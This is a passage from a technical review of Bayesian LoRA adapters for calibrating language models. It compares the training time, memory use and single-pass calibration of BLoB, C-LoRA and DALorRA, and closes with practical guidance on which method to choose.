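parameters. DALorRA adds just 8, one for each component's probability of being on. Relative to the plain adapter, the increases are 50%, 14% and 0.01%.

The number of parameters in C-LoRA's network doesn't depend on the width of the layer, which is an advantage in larger models. But the network's number of outputs grows with the square of the rank. At rank 32 with the same 64 hidden units, the network would have 135,232 parameters, slightly more than the 131,072 that BLoB would add.

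### Measured time and memory

Parameter counts don't predict running time well. Zhang and colleagues timed four methods on Winogrande-small, using Llama-3.1-8B and one A40 GPU. Each method trained for 2,000 steps, and the three Bayesian methods used ten samples at evaluation. The multiples are relative to the plain adapter.

| Method | Training | Evaluation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 1,237 s | 104 s | 7.7 GB |
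| BLoB | 1,316 s (1.06×) | 1,058 s (10.2×) | 8.2 GB |
| C-LoRA | 4,641 s (3.75×) | 715 s (6.9×) | 11.2 GB |
| DALorRA | 894 s (0.72×) | 810 s (7.8×) | 9.1 GB |

C-LoRA adds about a quarter as many parameters as BLoB but takes 3.5 times as long to train. Across the six datasets that Zhang and colleagues timed, its extra training time ranged only from 2,187 to 3,410 seconds, while the plain adapter's training time varied almost threefold. The extra time looks like a fixed delay of one to two seconds per step, probably from running many small operations one after another, so better code might remove much of it.

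The shorter schedule in the original C-LoRA experiments would also remove most of the difference in training time. Rahmati and colleagues trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most datasets. At the speeds in the table, that would take 58 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for the plain adapter's 5,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DALorRA's fast training to its sparsity, but that can't be the main reason. The whole adapter has only about 0.06% as many parameters as the model, so switching parts of it off would save very little computation. During training, the switches also take values between 0 and 1, so they don't turn parts fully off. On BoolQ, evaluating DALorRA with ten samples took only 4.4 times as long as the plain adapter's single pass, rather than the roughly tenfold time one would expect. Either the code shares work between samples or the plain adapter's code is less efficient,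 so the difference in timing is partly due to implementation.

In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, no sampling method was significantly faster than the others. Their peak memory was close to the plain adapter's because the ten samples run one at a time. Laplace-LoRA needed more memory, as described earlier, and was also slower than the plain adapter, although it doesn't run the model ten times. Training typically took 5 to 20 minutes per run for all methods, so the main burden of most Bayesian adapters is the extra computation for each question they answer.

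### Using the mean weights in a single pass

Replacing the random weights with their means avoids that overhead. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the following average ECEs, in percent, over the six usual datasets.

| Method | Mean weights, one pass | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| DALorRA | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| C-LoRA | 11.0 | 8.9 |

The plain adapter averaged 12.1%, so BLoB and DALorRA keep about 60% of their improvement without sampling. Their mean weights can be merged into the model, so predictions take no longer than usual. Rahmati and colleagues recommend C-LoRA's mean weights for users with limited computing power, but on this model those weights were hardly better calibrated than a plain adapter.

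### Choosing a method

The first constraint is access to the model. Users who receive only text can't use any of these adapters, and have to rely on sampled answers and the model's stated confidence. For users who can read the model's activations but can't fine-tune it, a small classifier that predicts errors is a reasonable choice if they have a few hundred labelled answers to train it on.

A plain adapter is usually enough for someone fine-tuning on 10,000 examples or more. Its calibration still needs to be checked on held-out questions, and fitting a temperature can correct any remaining overconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues likewise advise people who mainly want a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and fit a temperature. The validation questions should come from the same source as the questions the model will answer, since the Winogrande results suggest that a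 large set from a different source can do harm.

BLoB or ScalaBL is worth training alongside the temperature-scaled adapter when there are a few thousand examples or fewer, especially if the pretrained model knows little about the subject. Samplawski and colleagues consider these two methods and TFB the most promising. The Bayesian adapter is worth using if, on held-out questions, it is more accurate than the temperature-scaled one or has a clearly lower NLL. If there are too few labels to hold any out, BLoB and ScalaBL can still reduce overconfidence. TFB suits people who already have an adapter and can't retrain it, though its default tolerance often leaves the model overconfident.

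Latency can rule out sampling. On the timings above, BLoB's ten samples add about 0.75 seconds of computing time per question, or 209 hours for a million questions. That delay may be acceptable for overnight document review, but probably not for a live service. A live service could instead use BLoB's or DALorRA's mean weights and fit a temperature to them, without adding computing time per question.

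If the questions are likely to change after deployment, even a small labelled sample of the new kind is more useful than a general ranking of methods. A temperature fitted to familiar questions helped with new school and college subjects but not with a new notation. If the plain adapter is already well calibrated on familiar questions, a temperature fitted to them can't correct its calibration on new ones, so a Bayesian adapter is worth testing even if it is somewhat less accurate on the familiar questions.

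C-LoRA trains slowly and is inconsistently calibrated on newer models, so it is hard to recommend as a first choice. It would make sense only if it beat both BLoB and a temperature-scaled adapter on the user's held-out questions.

Sampling is easiest to justify when labels are expensive. At BLoB's measured speed, scoring 1,000 candidates to select ten questions for labeling takes about 14 minutes. That is a short wait if each label takes a radiologist several minutes. The finished adapter can still answer questions in a single pass.
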